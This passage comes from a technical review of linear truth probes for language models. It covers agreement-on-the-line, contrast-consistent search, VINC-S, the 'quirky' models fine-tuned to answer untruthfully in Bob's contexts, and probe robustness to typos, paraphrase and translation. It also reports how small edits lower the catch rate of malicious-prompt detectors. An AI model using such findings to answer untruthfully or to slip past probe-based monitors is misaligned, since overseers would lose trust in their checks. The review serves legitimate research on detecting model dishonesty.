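The failure on CelebA may be due to a correlation between hair colour and gender. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, but the test photographs mostly show blond men. Yu and colleagues report that standard models tend to classify these men as not blond, with high confidence. An altered copy of a photograph still shows a man, so we would expect the wrong answer to be stable. To check whether the narrow test group caused the failure, they also ran the predictors on single categories of another dataset, which have no such strong correlation with an irrelevant attribute. Neighbourhood invariance had rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.85 on these categories.

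The same problem could affect a probe that reads a nuisance attribute, a property distinct from the target but correlated with it, as a city is correlated with a country.

### Agreement between classifiers

Researchers can also compare different classifiers on the same input, instead of one classifier on several copies of an input. Earlier work had found that OOD accuracy is often a linear function of in-distribution (ID) accuracy across many models. Finding that line requires labels for the OOD data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that unlabelled data can often reveal it. They measured agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, and observed that it follows nearly the same line as accuracy:

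Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ from the previous section. It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the points fit a line better.

To estimate a network's OOD accuracy, one first measures how often many pairs of networks agree on ID and OOD inputs, and uses these rates to fit a and b. One then puts the network's ID accuracy, measured on labelled validation data, into the first equation. For CIFAR-10.1, a new set of images in the style of CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with an ID accuracy of 95 per cent, this line gives an estimated OOD accuracy of 88.6 per cent, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9 per cent.

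Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal when the method is unreliable. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy (R² = 0.26) nor agreement (R² = 0.23) followed a line, and the poor fit for agreement could be seen without labels. In *ODP-Bench*, the agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, including both text datasets, but it had negative rank correlations on Camelyon17 and CheXpert.

Baek and colleagues found matching accuracy and agreement lines only for neural networks. Linear models trained directly on CIFAR-10 images had accuracies on the same line as the networks', but their agreement followed a different line. Linear probes are also linear models, but they take a network's activations as input instead of pixels.

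### Linear heads on a frozen network

That difference in input matters. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) includes an experiment that closely resembles probing. The researchers froze CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and trained many linear classifiers, or heads, on its output. They varied one source of randomness at a time: the head's starting weights, the order of the training data, or which tenth of the data the head trained on.

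Agreement was linear in all three cases, but it matched the accuracy line only when the starting weights varied. Heads that differed in data order or data subset agreed almost as often on OOD images as on ID images, even though their accuracy had fallen, so they must have been making many of the same new errors. Shared errors like these make agreement suggest higher accuracy than the heads have, just as consistent errors make stability under paraphrase too optimistic a measure.

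On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, the estimates of OOD accuracy were off by an average of 15 per cent of the true value when the starting weights varied, 37 per cent when the data order varied and 36 per cent when the data subset varied. Even varying the starting weights did not help with some corruptions. On images with Gaussian noise, one version of the method had an average error of 66 per cent, and the confidence threshold did better. The agreement line fitted poorly on those images, which was a warning that the estimates could be unreliable.

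The source of randomness mattered less when the researchers fine-tuned whole language models. On one set of sentence pairs, the error was 11.7 per cent with varied starting weights and about 15.5 per cent with the other sources of randomness. Fine-tuning changes the network under the head as well as the head itself, so the classifiers can differ in more ways.

The paper doesn't explain why the starting weights matter, but the mathematics of probes suggests when they could. In logistic regression, each step of gradient descent changes w by a weighted sum of the training activations. Any part of the starting w at right angles to all those activations never changes, and it can affect the scores of new inputs. The city probe described earlier had 4,096 weights and 1,116 training examples, so gradient descent would leave at least 2,980 dimensions of w unchanged. A penalty on large weights would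 shrink this unchanged part, and a difference-of-means probe has no starting weights. The CLIP heads had more training images than features, so the more likely reason their starting weights mattered is that training stopped before the heads converged.

Retraining a probe from several random starts therefore does not always produce a varied set. If the fitting method gives nearly the same direction each time, the probes will agree on OOD data whether or not they are right.

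### From networks to probes

None of these studies correlates flip rate with OOD accuracy across a population of language-model probes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls neighbourhood invariance a promising direction for predicting OOD behaviour, but it is a position paper and reports no experiments with probes. The case for using stability to choose a probe rests on an analogy with whole networks, and the analogy is weak in an important respect.

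Whole networks differ in their representations, and one trained on more data may form features that are both more useful and less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Stability and accuracy would then rise together, as Deng and colleagues saw in the networks that had learned from additional images. But competing probes are often trained on the same layer of the same model. These probes have the same features available and differ only in direction and offset, so a better representation cannot explain why one generalises better than another.

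Choosing the probe that is more stable under paraphrasing can mean choosing the one that generalises worse. Suppose an activation contains two relevant numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is +1 when the city and country in the statement are strongly associated and −1 when they are not, and it matches the first in 98 per cent of the training data. Paraphrasing adds Gaussian noise to both, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for truth and 0.25 for association. A probe that uses only the truth number is right on every original statement and changes its answer on 2.3 per cent of paraphrases. A probe that uses only the association number is right on 98 per cent of the originals and changes its answer on about 0.003 per cent of paraphrases. On new data where association is unrelated to truth, the truth probe is still right on every original statement, but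 the association probe is right only half the time.

Real activations may not look like this. If paraphrasing disturbed association more than truth, the more stable probe would be the better one. Whether stability predicts better or worse generalisation depends on which features the augmentation disturbs, and we can't infer this for directions within one layer of a language model from a correlation across ImageNet networks.

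The evidence applies better to comparisons between probes on different layers or models. These probes read different representations, so choosing among them is more like choosing among networks. Comparing one probe's stability across datasets may also be useful. For each of three fixed networks, Deng and colleagues compared effective invariance with accuracy across many corrupted versions of ImageNet and found correlations above 0.93. By analogy, a probe that flips much more often on new data than on its original test set may well be less accurate on the new data. A low flip rate on the new data would be weaker evidence of high accuracy.

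A direct test would fit many probes to one layer, varying the training sample, the fitting method and the penalty on large weights, and compare their flip rates with their accuracy on several OOD datasets. The most informative comparison would be among probes with similar ID accuracy, because an ordinary held-out test already identifies those with poor ID accuracy. The same experiment could test whether flip rate predicts transfer better than Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS), a measure of the angle between probe directions.

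## Training a truth probe to ignore paraphrase

Researchers can train a probe to be stable under paraphrase instead of choosing the most stable of several finished probes. This is worth trying because probes can fail on reworded questions, as the honesty direction in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* did when it fell close to chance. But stability cannot be the only goal, because a probe that gives the same output for every input is perfectly stable. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* found a similar problem when it trained a model only to give matching answers to paraphrases. The model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, so the paper had to add a second term to the training objective for correct answers.

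Labels make it easy to train a probe to ignore paraphrase. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) assumes that a faithful rewording keeps the original's label, and trains its detector to treat the two versions alike. Truth probes are harder to train this way because some of their intended uses involve questions whose answers people cannot check. Researchers have therefore looked for logical properties of truth that could replace some or all of the labels.

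### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a linear probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so the probabilities that a truth probe gives them should add up to 1.

CCS starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It records the model's activation at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". The probe then converts its score for each text into a probability, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

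(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part is the consistency loss and the second is the confidence loss. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have no consistency loss, but its confidence loss would be 0.25.

The loss stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so CCS does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two possible accuracies. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with prompt wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, about half that of the models' answers.

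A simpler contrast-pair method, abbreviated CRC, did almost as well, averaging 70.1 per cent even though its formula has no explicit consistency loss. It subtracts each "No" activation from the matching "Yes" activation and takes the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with only the confidence loss were 81 to 100 per cent accurate, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for those trained with only the consistency loss. Training for consistency alone tends to find directions along which the activations barely vary. Both probabilities in a pair are then close to 0.5, so they add up to about 1 whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions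 with more variance. Schouten and Bloem argue that, along a good direction, the sum of paired scores should be small relative to the variance of the individual scores. This is also a reason to measure stability under paraphrase by the variance ratio rather than by raw movement.

### VINC-S: adding paraphrases

EleutherAI, an AI research group, extended the contrast-pair method to paraphrases. Its method, VINC-S, is named after its ingredients: variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. VINC-S begins with clusters, each containing several paraphrases of one statement and the same number of paraphrases of its negation. The centroid of each set of paraphrases is their average activation.

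For a direction w of length 1, VINC-S adds up four quantities, each multiplied by a weight that the researcher chooses:

| Term | What it adds to the total |
|---|---|
| Confidence (variance) | The variance of the centroids' scores, for statements and for negations |
| Paraphrase invariance | Minus the average variance of scores within a cluster, for statements and for negations |
| Negation consistency | Minus twice the covariance between the centroid scores of statements and their negations |
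| Supervision | The variance between the mean scores of examples labelled true and false |

The negation term is high when a statement's score tends to rise as its negation's score falls. The contrast-pair method includes this term implicitly. It maximises the variance of the difference between the two scores, Var(A − B), which equals Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B) and so combines the confidence and negation terms. Using only the supervision term gives the difference-of-means direction. The contrast-pair and difference-of-means methods are therefore both special cases of VINC-S.

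Each quantity can be written as wᵀMw, where M is a matrix computed from the activations. For example, the variance of the scores along w is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. With weights α, β, γ and δ, the total is wᵀAw, where

A = αA_confidence + βA_invariance + γA_consistency + δA_supervision.

At the maximum, Aw = λw for some number λ, so w is an eigenvector of A and λ is its eigenvalue. The total then equals λ, so the solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Unlike CCS, this method requires no gradient descent and does not depend on a random starting point. It does not determine the sign of w, which EleutherAI chose using labelled examples.

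The toy example from the previous section shows how the terms interact. In that example, paraphrase disturbed truth (standard deviation 0.5) more than association (0.25). Suppose +1 and −1 are equally common for both features, and each cluster has enough paraphrases for the noise to average out of its centroid. Negating a statement reverses its truth but leaves the association unchanged.

| Term, with a weight of 1 | Truth direction | Association direction |
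|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2 | 2 |
| Paraphrase invariance | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Negation consistency | 2 | −2 |

With only the confidence and invariance terms, VINC-S selects association, which scores 1.875 against 1.5 for truth. Adding the negation consistency term reverses the result, with truth scoring 3.5 and association −0.125. Truth would still score higher without the invariance term.

The invariance term has little to remove if paraphrases hardly change the scores. In Qwen2-7B, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found 17 times as much variance between correct and incorrect answers as among rewordings of the same answer. But those rewordings only added openings such as "Simply put".

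### The test on quirky models

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on a benchmark from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), in which Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. Each of the 12 tasks has its own kind of error. In the addition task, for instance, Bob's answers treat a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, so 41 + 27 = 78 counts as true. Fine-tuning eight base models on each of the 12 tasks gave 96 quirky models.

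The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and applies it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. For addition, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number. The labels are always the correct answers, so a probe that only predicts the model's output will do well in training and badly in the test. This setup imitates a situation where people can check easy answers but must rely on the probe for hard ones, which the model may answer untruthfully.

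For each probe, Mallen and colleagues selected the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. At these layers, the best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.79. Probes fitted to the correct answers in Alice's contexts reached 0.87 on her hard questions, and probes fitted to Bob's erroneous labels reached 0.53 on his. Logistic regression on contrast pairs therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, while CCS and the contrast-pair method each recovered 54 per cent.

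The unsupervised methods were also sensitive to wording. In Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67 per cent of the gap when every question used the same template, but none of it with a mixture of at least ten templates. The contrast-pair method fell from 59 to 6 per cent, while difference of means on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 71. Ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" restored CCS to 52 per cent and the contrast-pair method to 64, so a uniform prompt format provided much of the robustness to wording that one might want from an invariance term.

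EleutherAI tried VINC-S with varied templates and with this standardised kind, and swept over the weights of the four terms. It also erased linear information about which paraphrase each activation came from. These are the results with standardised templates, averaged over all layers:

| Method | AUROC on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| VINC-S, best settings | 0.648 |
| Difference of means | 0.63 |
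| Contrast-pair method (CRC) | 0.611 |

The averages include uninformative layers, so they are not comparable with the 0.79 from selected layers. EleutherAI calls all the effects small and concludes that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". This may overstate the benefit, because EleutherAI reports that the best settings were all those that used the variance term and omitted negation consistency, so the gain cannot be credited to invariance in particular. The negation term, which recovered the truth direction in the toy example, reduced performance here. The contrast pairs may be part of the reason, because they ended with an answer token that the models had not seen in that position during fine-tuning.

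EleutherAI also cites a negative result on paraphrase invariance from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied strong models trained on labels from weaker ones. EleutherAI still thinks the idea is worth testing again on more capable models. The case for invariance assumes that a model, like a logically consistent person, is about equally confident in two statements with the same meaning, and EleutherAI expects this to be truer of more capable models.

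### Why arbitrary features can pass

Consistency may not identify truth, even in a perfectly consistent model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can have a CCS loss of zero.

Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = g(q) and p⁻ = 1 − g(q), where g is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. For example, g(q) could be 1 when q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives g(q). With the even-letters rule, the probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although its answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

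A second theorem applies to any existing probe, since real probes output probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If we replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on some of the questions, the sum p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 changes sign, but its square stays the same. The confidence loss is also unchanged if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use. Since we can choose which answers to reverse, every possible set of answers has a probe with the same loss as the original.

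The construction extends to paraphrase. A probe can assign the value g to every wording of a statement and 1 − g to every wording of its negation. The variance within clusters and the flip rate are then both zero, and every negation changes the answer. If g is wrong about half the statements, all those mistakes are consistent errors. Without labels, neither the invariance term nor the negation term can distinguish this probe from a perfect one.

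The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Even if a linear probe fits arbitrary labels in training, its predictions on new questions depend on the features that the model represents. The CCS loss does not favour truth over other features, so if CCS finds truth, the reason must lie in the model's activations, the prompts or the fitting method.

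Stricter logical tests could exclude some features that a probe might mistake for truth. For example, "A and B" is true only if both parts are, and a rule based on the number of letters would soon violate this. But the beliefs of a consistent person who is mistaken about the facts would pass. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps to predict what they write. More capable models might therefore be more consistent, as EleutherAI hopes, but also contain more coherent sets of beliefs that a probe could find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general will not directly help with AI alignment, and above 95 per cent that CCS will not.

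### What the probes find in practice

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether CCS would learn such features. They added "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and the contrast-pair method also learned the added words.

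In a more natural version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not have detected Alice's beliefs as such, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word for her opinion matched the final word. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

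Schouten and Bloem later found the same problem without planted words. Their method ranks directions by how contrast-consistent they are, so a researcher can see when several features compete. On a dataset of everyday cause-and-effect questions, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70 per cent accuracy.

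In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, the contrast-pair method and several alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B. In mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

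As a remedy, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this in a smaller set of experiments and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

### Polarity-aware CCS

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use CCS to measure how consistently a model represents harmful and safe claims, not to improve the probe. Their method, PA-CCS, takes pairs such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", adds "Yes" or "No" to each statement, and records the probe's four probabilities, S_yes and S_no for the safe statement and H_yes and H_no for the harmful one.

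Polar consistency compares agreeing with one statement to rejecting the other:

PC = ½[(S_yes − H_no)² + (S_no − H_yes)²] × sign(S_yes − H_yes) × sign(H_no − S_no).

It is close to zero when these responses match, and negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = S_yes × H_yes + S_no × H_no.

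With S_yes = 0.92, S_no = 0.08, H_yes = 0.11 and H_no = 0.89, PC is 0.001 and CI is 0.17, both good values. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a perfect PC of zero, but its CI is 0.5.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the metrics to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, 28 per cent of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 1.6 per cent in the smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models generally had higher accuracy and lower values of both metrics. Among the larger models, the median values associated with at least 75 per cent accuracy were 0.055 for PC and 0.410 for CI, the latter not far below the 0.5 of an uninformative probe.

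As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by an average of 0.274 and CI by 0.322. PC and CI differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between pairs built by negation and a mixed set that also included freely worded opposites. They conclude that the metrics respond to meaning and not to surface patterns. The control shows that "not" matters, but a probe that combined some other feature of the statement with the presence of "not" would also respond to its removal.

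The metrics also cannot show whether a model favours the safe or the harmful statement, because swapping the two probabilities leaves both formulas unchanged. In the paper's illustration, a model that accepts the harmful statement and rejects the safe one has a PC of 0.003 and a CI of 0.20, almost the same as the model that does the opposite. Telling the two models apart requires knowing which statements are harmful and which end of the probe's direction means "true", and CCS does not provide either piece of information.

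## Testing truth probes on typos, reordered sentences and translations

A probe can learn to ignore wording only if the model still represents truth in a readable form when the wording changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by altering true and false statements and measuring how well probes could still separate them.

### The experiment

The study covered ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma families. One of its four datasets, True-False, contains simple statements on six topics, such as cities and animals. The other three contain questions, which the researchers turned into statements by joining each question to one of its candidate answers. OpenBookQA questions often need some reasoning, TruthfulQA questions target common misconceptions, and MMLU covers dozens of academic and professional subjects.

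Haller and colleagues made one to five random character errors in each statement, or added a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters. They used software to reorder sentences in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have". They translated the statements into French and Spanish with a translation model. They also negated the statements, which reverses the correct labels.

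They then trained a separate set of probes on each altered version, using the activation at the last token. Each set included a linear probe and a small neural network. A third method, P(True), uses no probe. For this, they showed the model six worked examples, asked it whether a new statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

To put all the alterations on one scale, the study used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

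perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it).

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text, so two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4. Text unlike a model's training data should have a high perplexity. Haller and colleagues checked this for OLMo 7B Instruct, using OLMo's public training data. Versions of the True-False statements with higher perplexity tended to have word sequences that were rarer in the training data (the correlation between perplexity and frequency was −0.69).

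For each model, dataset and method, they fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. A slope of zero means the method works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar text, and a negative slope means it gets worse as the text becomes less familiar.

### The results

With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and all three got worse as perplexity rose. The paper's main text gives a slope of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural network. Its tables swap these numbers, but the difference is negligible given standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08. P(True), which uses the model's own verdicts, had a slope of −0.64.

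The tables give these slopes for the linear probe:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.77 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −0.36 | −0.49 | −0.23 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −0.30 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
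| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.47 | −0.68 | −1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The largest Llama model had the steepest slope on every dataset. On True-False, P(True) showed the opposite pattern, with slopes of −0.71, −0.64 and −0.37 for the 3B, 8B and 70B models. The two OLMo 2 models had similar slopes despite their different sizes, so the results do not support a general rule about scale.

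Haller and colleagues also examined the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in a standard test. AUROC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it fell at least as steeply when the questions were altered. The neural network's slope was −0.67 on the correctly answered questions and −0.53 on the full set, and the slopes for P(True) were −0.67 and −0.59.

For typos, stray punctuation and Yoda word order, AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC more, although it barely changed perplexity. Negation did not change perplexity or the AUROC of either kind of probe.

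### How far the slopes can be compared

The slopes that the paper calls standardised cannot be standardised in the usual sense. In a regression with one predictor, the fully standardised slope equals the correlation and so lies between −1 and 1, but the neural network's slope for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU was −5.30. At least one of the variables must be on another scale, and the slopes may depend on how widely perplexity varies.

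Suppose probe AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 for two models, while perplexity rises from 20 to 60 for one and from 10 to 30 for the other. The slope of AUROC against perplexity is twice as steep for the second model, although both probes lost the same amount of AUROC. Larger models usually predict text better, so their perplexities may span a narrower range. This could explain part of the steep decline for Llama 70B.

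It could also explain why Haller and colleagues found that MMLU subjects with low perplexity, which should be well covered in training, were often less robust. US history had an average perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80, compared with 19.3 and −0.20 for electrical engineering. But the history questions contain long passages, averaging 215 words or tokens. A few typos in a long passage would raise its average perplexity only slightly, so a moderate fall in AUROC would produce a steep slope.

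A slope is hard to interpret without the starting AUROC. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because it started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. College mathematics had a slope of only −0.19, but it started at 0.52. Most of the Gemma models' linear probes had a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. A working probe would normally vary a little between versions by chance, so these probes may have been stuck at an AUROC of 0.5, which would produce the same numbers.

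The sign of the slopes is more certain than their size. Every Llama and OLMo model had a negative slope on every dataset, with both kinds of probe.

### Retrained and frozen probes

Most robustness tests train a probe on one set of texts, freeze it, and apply it to another. If the frozen probe fails, the model may no longer represent truth in a linearly readable way, or it may represent truth along a different direction. The probe may also have learned a poor direction, such as one that tracks a correlate of truth. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered version of the texts to rule out the last two explanations.

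Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, give a toy example in which the direction that separates true from false claims changes between languages. In English, two true claims have activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two false ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A probe that uses the first number separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7), and the false ones are at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The frozen English probe gives both groups scores of 4 and 6, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe retrained on the Arabic activations would use the second number and reach an AUROC of 1.

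Running both kinds of probe on the same altered text helps to identify the cause of a failure:

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Truth is still readable in a similar direction |
| Fails | Works | Truth is readable, but the old direction does not fit |
| Fails | Fails | Truth is not linearly readable at this layer and token, or the alteration removed it from the text |
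| Works | Fails | The retraining went wrong, perhaps from too little data |

Negation is an example of the second row. Frozen city probes from the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, but Haller and colleagues' retrained probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals. They conclude that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes, not the representations.

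Someone who plans to deploy a probe still needs the frozen test, because a deployed probe will run on altered text without being retrained on it. A retrained probe can also learn correlates of truth in the new text, so a high score after retraining is as ambiguous as any other high held-out score.

### A frozen probe without a baseline

The honesty direction whose AUROC fell from nearly 1 to close to chance on paraphrased questions was a frozen probe. *When LLMs Learn to Be Consistently Wrong* (Zolfaghari, 2026), another version of the same study, describes how the probe was built. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. The probe had to identify which copy had produced an activation, not judge whether a statement was true.

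These results don't show that paraphrasing caused the drop, because the high and low scores come from different questions. The score near 1 comes from cross-validation on the original data, and the low scores come from paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. Zolfaghari reports no score for those 106 questions in their original wording. In four of the models, probes trained on TruthfulQA worked perfectly on unaltered MMLU questions, which suggests that new questions alone do not make the probes fail.

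However, the copies used for the paraphrase test may also have had different fine-tuning settings, because the original computing environment was no longer available. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies on data unrelated to honesty, a probe could still distinguish them with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. If the honesty direction relied partly on differences left by fine-tuning, it could fail on a new pair of copies even if the wording stayed the same. A fair test would apply one frozen direction to one pair of copies, using the same questions before and after paraphrasing.

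*The Confidence Manifold* reports a frozen probe that did much better. The probe was trained on the original answers to some TruthfulQA questions and had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to other questions. But the rewording only added an opening to each answer, so the end of the answer was unchanged.

### Where the change falls

The position of a change matters greatly to a probe that reads one token. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and measured how far the activations rotated. At the altered token, the rotation averaged between 43 and 56 degrees in three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect fell below 15 per cent of its initial size within about ten tokens.

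A typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the final activation by 4.7 degrees. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees, not far below the average of 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts.

Haller and colleagues probed the last token of each statement, so part of the decline they found may come from edits near that token. In a short statement, even a random typo is likely to be near the end. Inserting punctuation every five characters always puts a mark near the end, and Yoda word order changes which word comes last.

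Reading activations at a later token can make a probe more robust to small edits. David and colleagues tested this on probes that detect malicious prompts, making about three small edits per message, mostly near the end. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent, although AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. They then added about 30 tokens of fixed text after each message and trained a new probe on the last of these tokens. This probe caught 99.3 per cent of malicious prompts without the edits and 98.7 per cent with them, so the information was still readable after the edited text. The same method could show whether truth is also readable a few tokens after a misspelt statement.

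Haller and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on the original statements and used it for every altered version. If a model needs more layers to interpret a misspelt word, truth might become readable at a later layer than the one they probed.

Some alterations may also remove information needed to judge a statement. A typo can change a date or a name, and several typos in a short statement can make its subject unrecognisable. Human accuracy on the same altered statements would give a useful upper limit. The decline in P(True) shows that the model was often worse at judging these statements too, so a weaker probe score does not necessarily mean the probe missed information the model contained.

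### Conflicting evidence on translation

Haller and colleagues conclude that translation breaks the representation of truth, but Ahmad and colleagues found that probes could still detect truth in translated claims. They tested eight models on 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages, fitting on half of the claims and testing on the other half. On the Arabic claims, a three-billion-parameter Llama model's own verdicts were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.523, while a linear probe on its activations reached 0.871. Across all eight models, the probes averaged 0.910 on the non-English claims, compared with 0.823 for the models' own verdicts.

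Ahmad and colleagues also found evidence that the direction had moved. Without using true-or-false labels, they fitted a rotation and a shift that brought the activations for Arabic claims close to those for the same claims in English. When they applied this transformation at up to three layers, chosen with the help of labels, the small Llama model's own AUROC on Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. A rotation and a shift preserve all distances between activations, so they add no information about truth and only put existing information into a form that the rest of the network uses better.

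The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Ahmad and colleagues asked the model for a verdict and read the activation where its answer would begin, whereas Haller and colleagues read the activation at the end of a bare statement. Ahmad and colleagues also chose layers separately for each language and used translations from an existing multilingual dataset. Changing one of these choices at a time could identify which matters.

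An older study, *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), found that probes can still work on translated statements without retraining. It trained small neural-network probes on English statements and tested them on French and Polish ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.5 for guessing on the study's balanced data and 1 for a perfect ranking, ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 in French and from 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish. Scores were generally highest for the larger models. For those models at least, the direction of truth in French and Polish cannot have been entirely different from the one in English.

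### Stable averages, unstable answers

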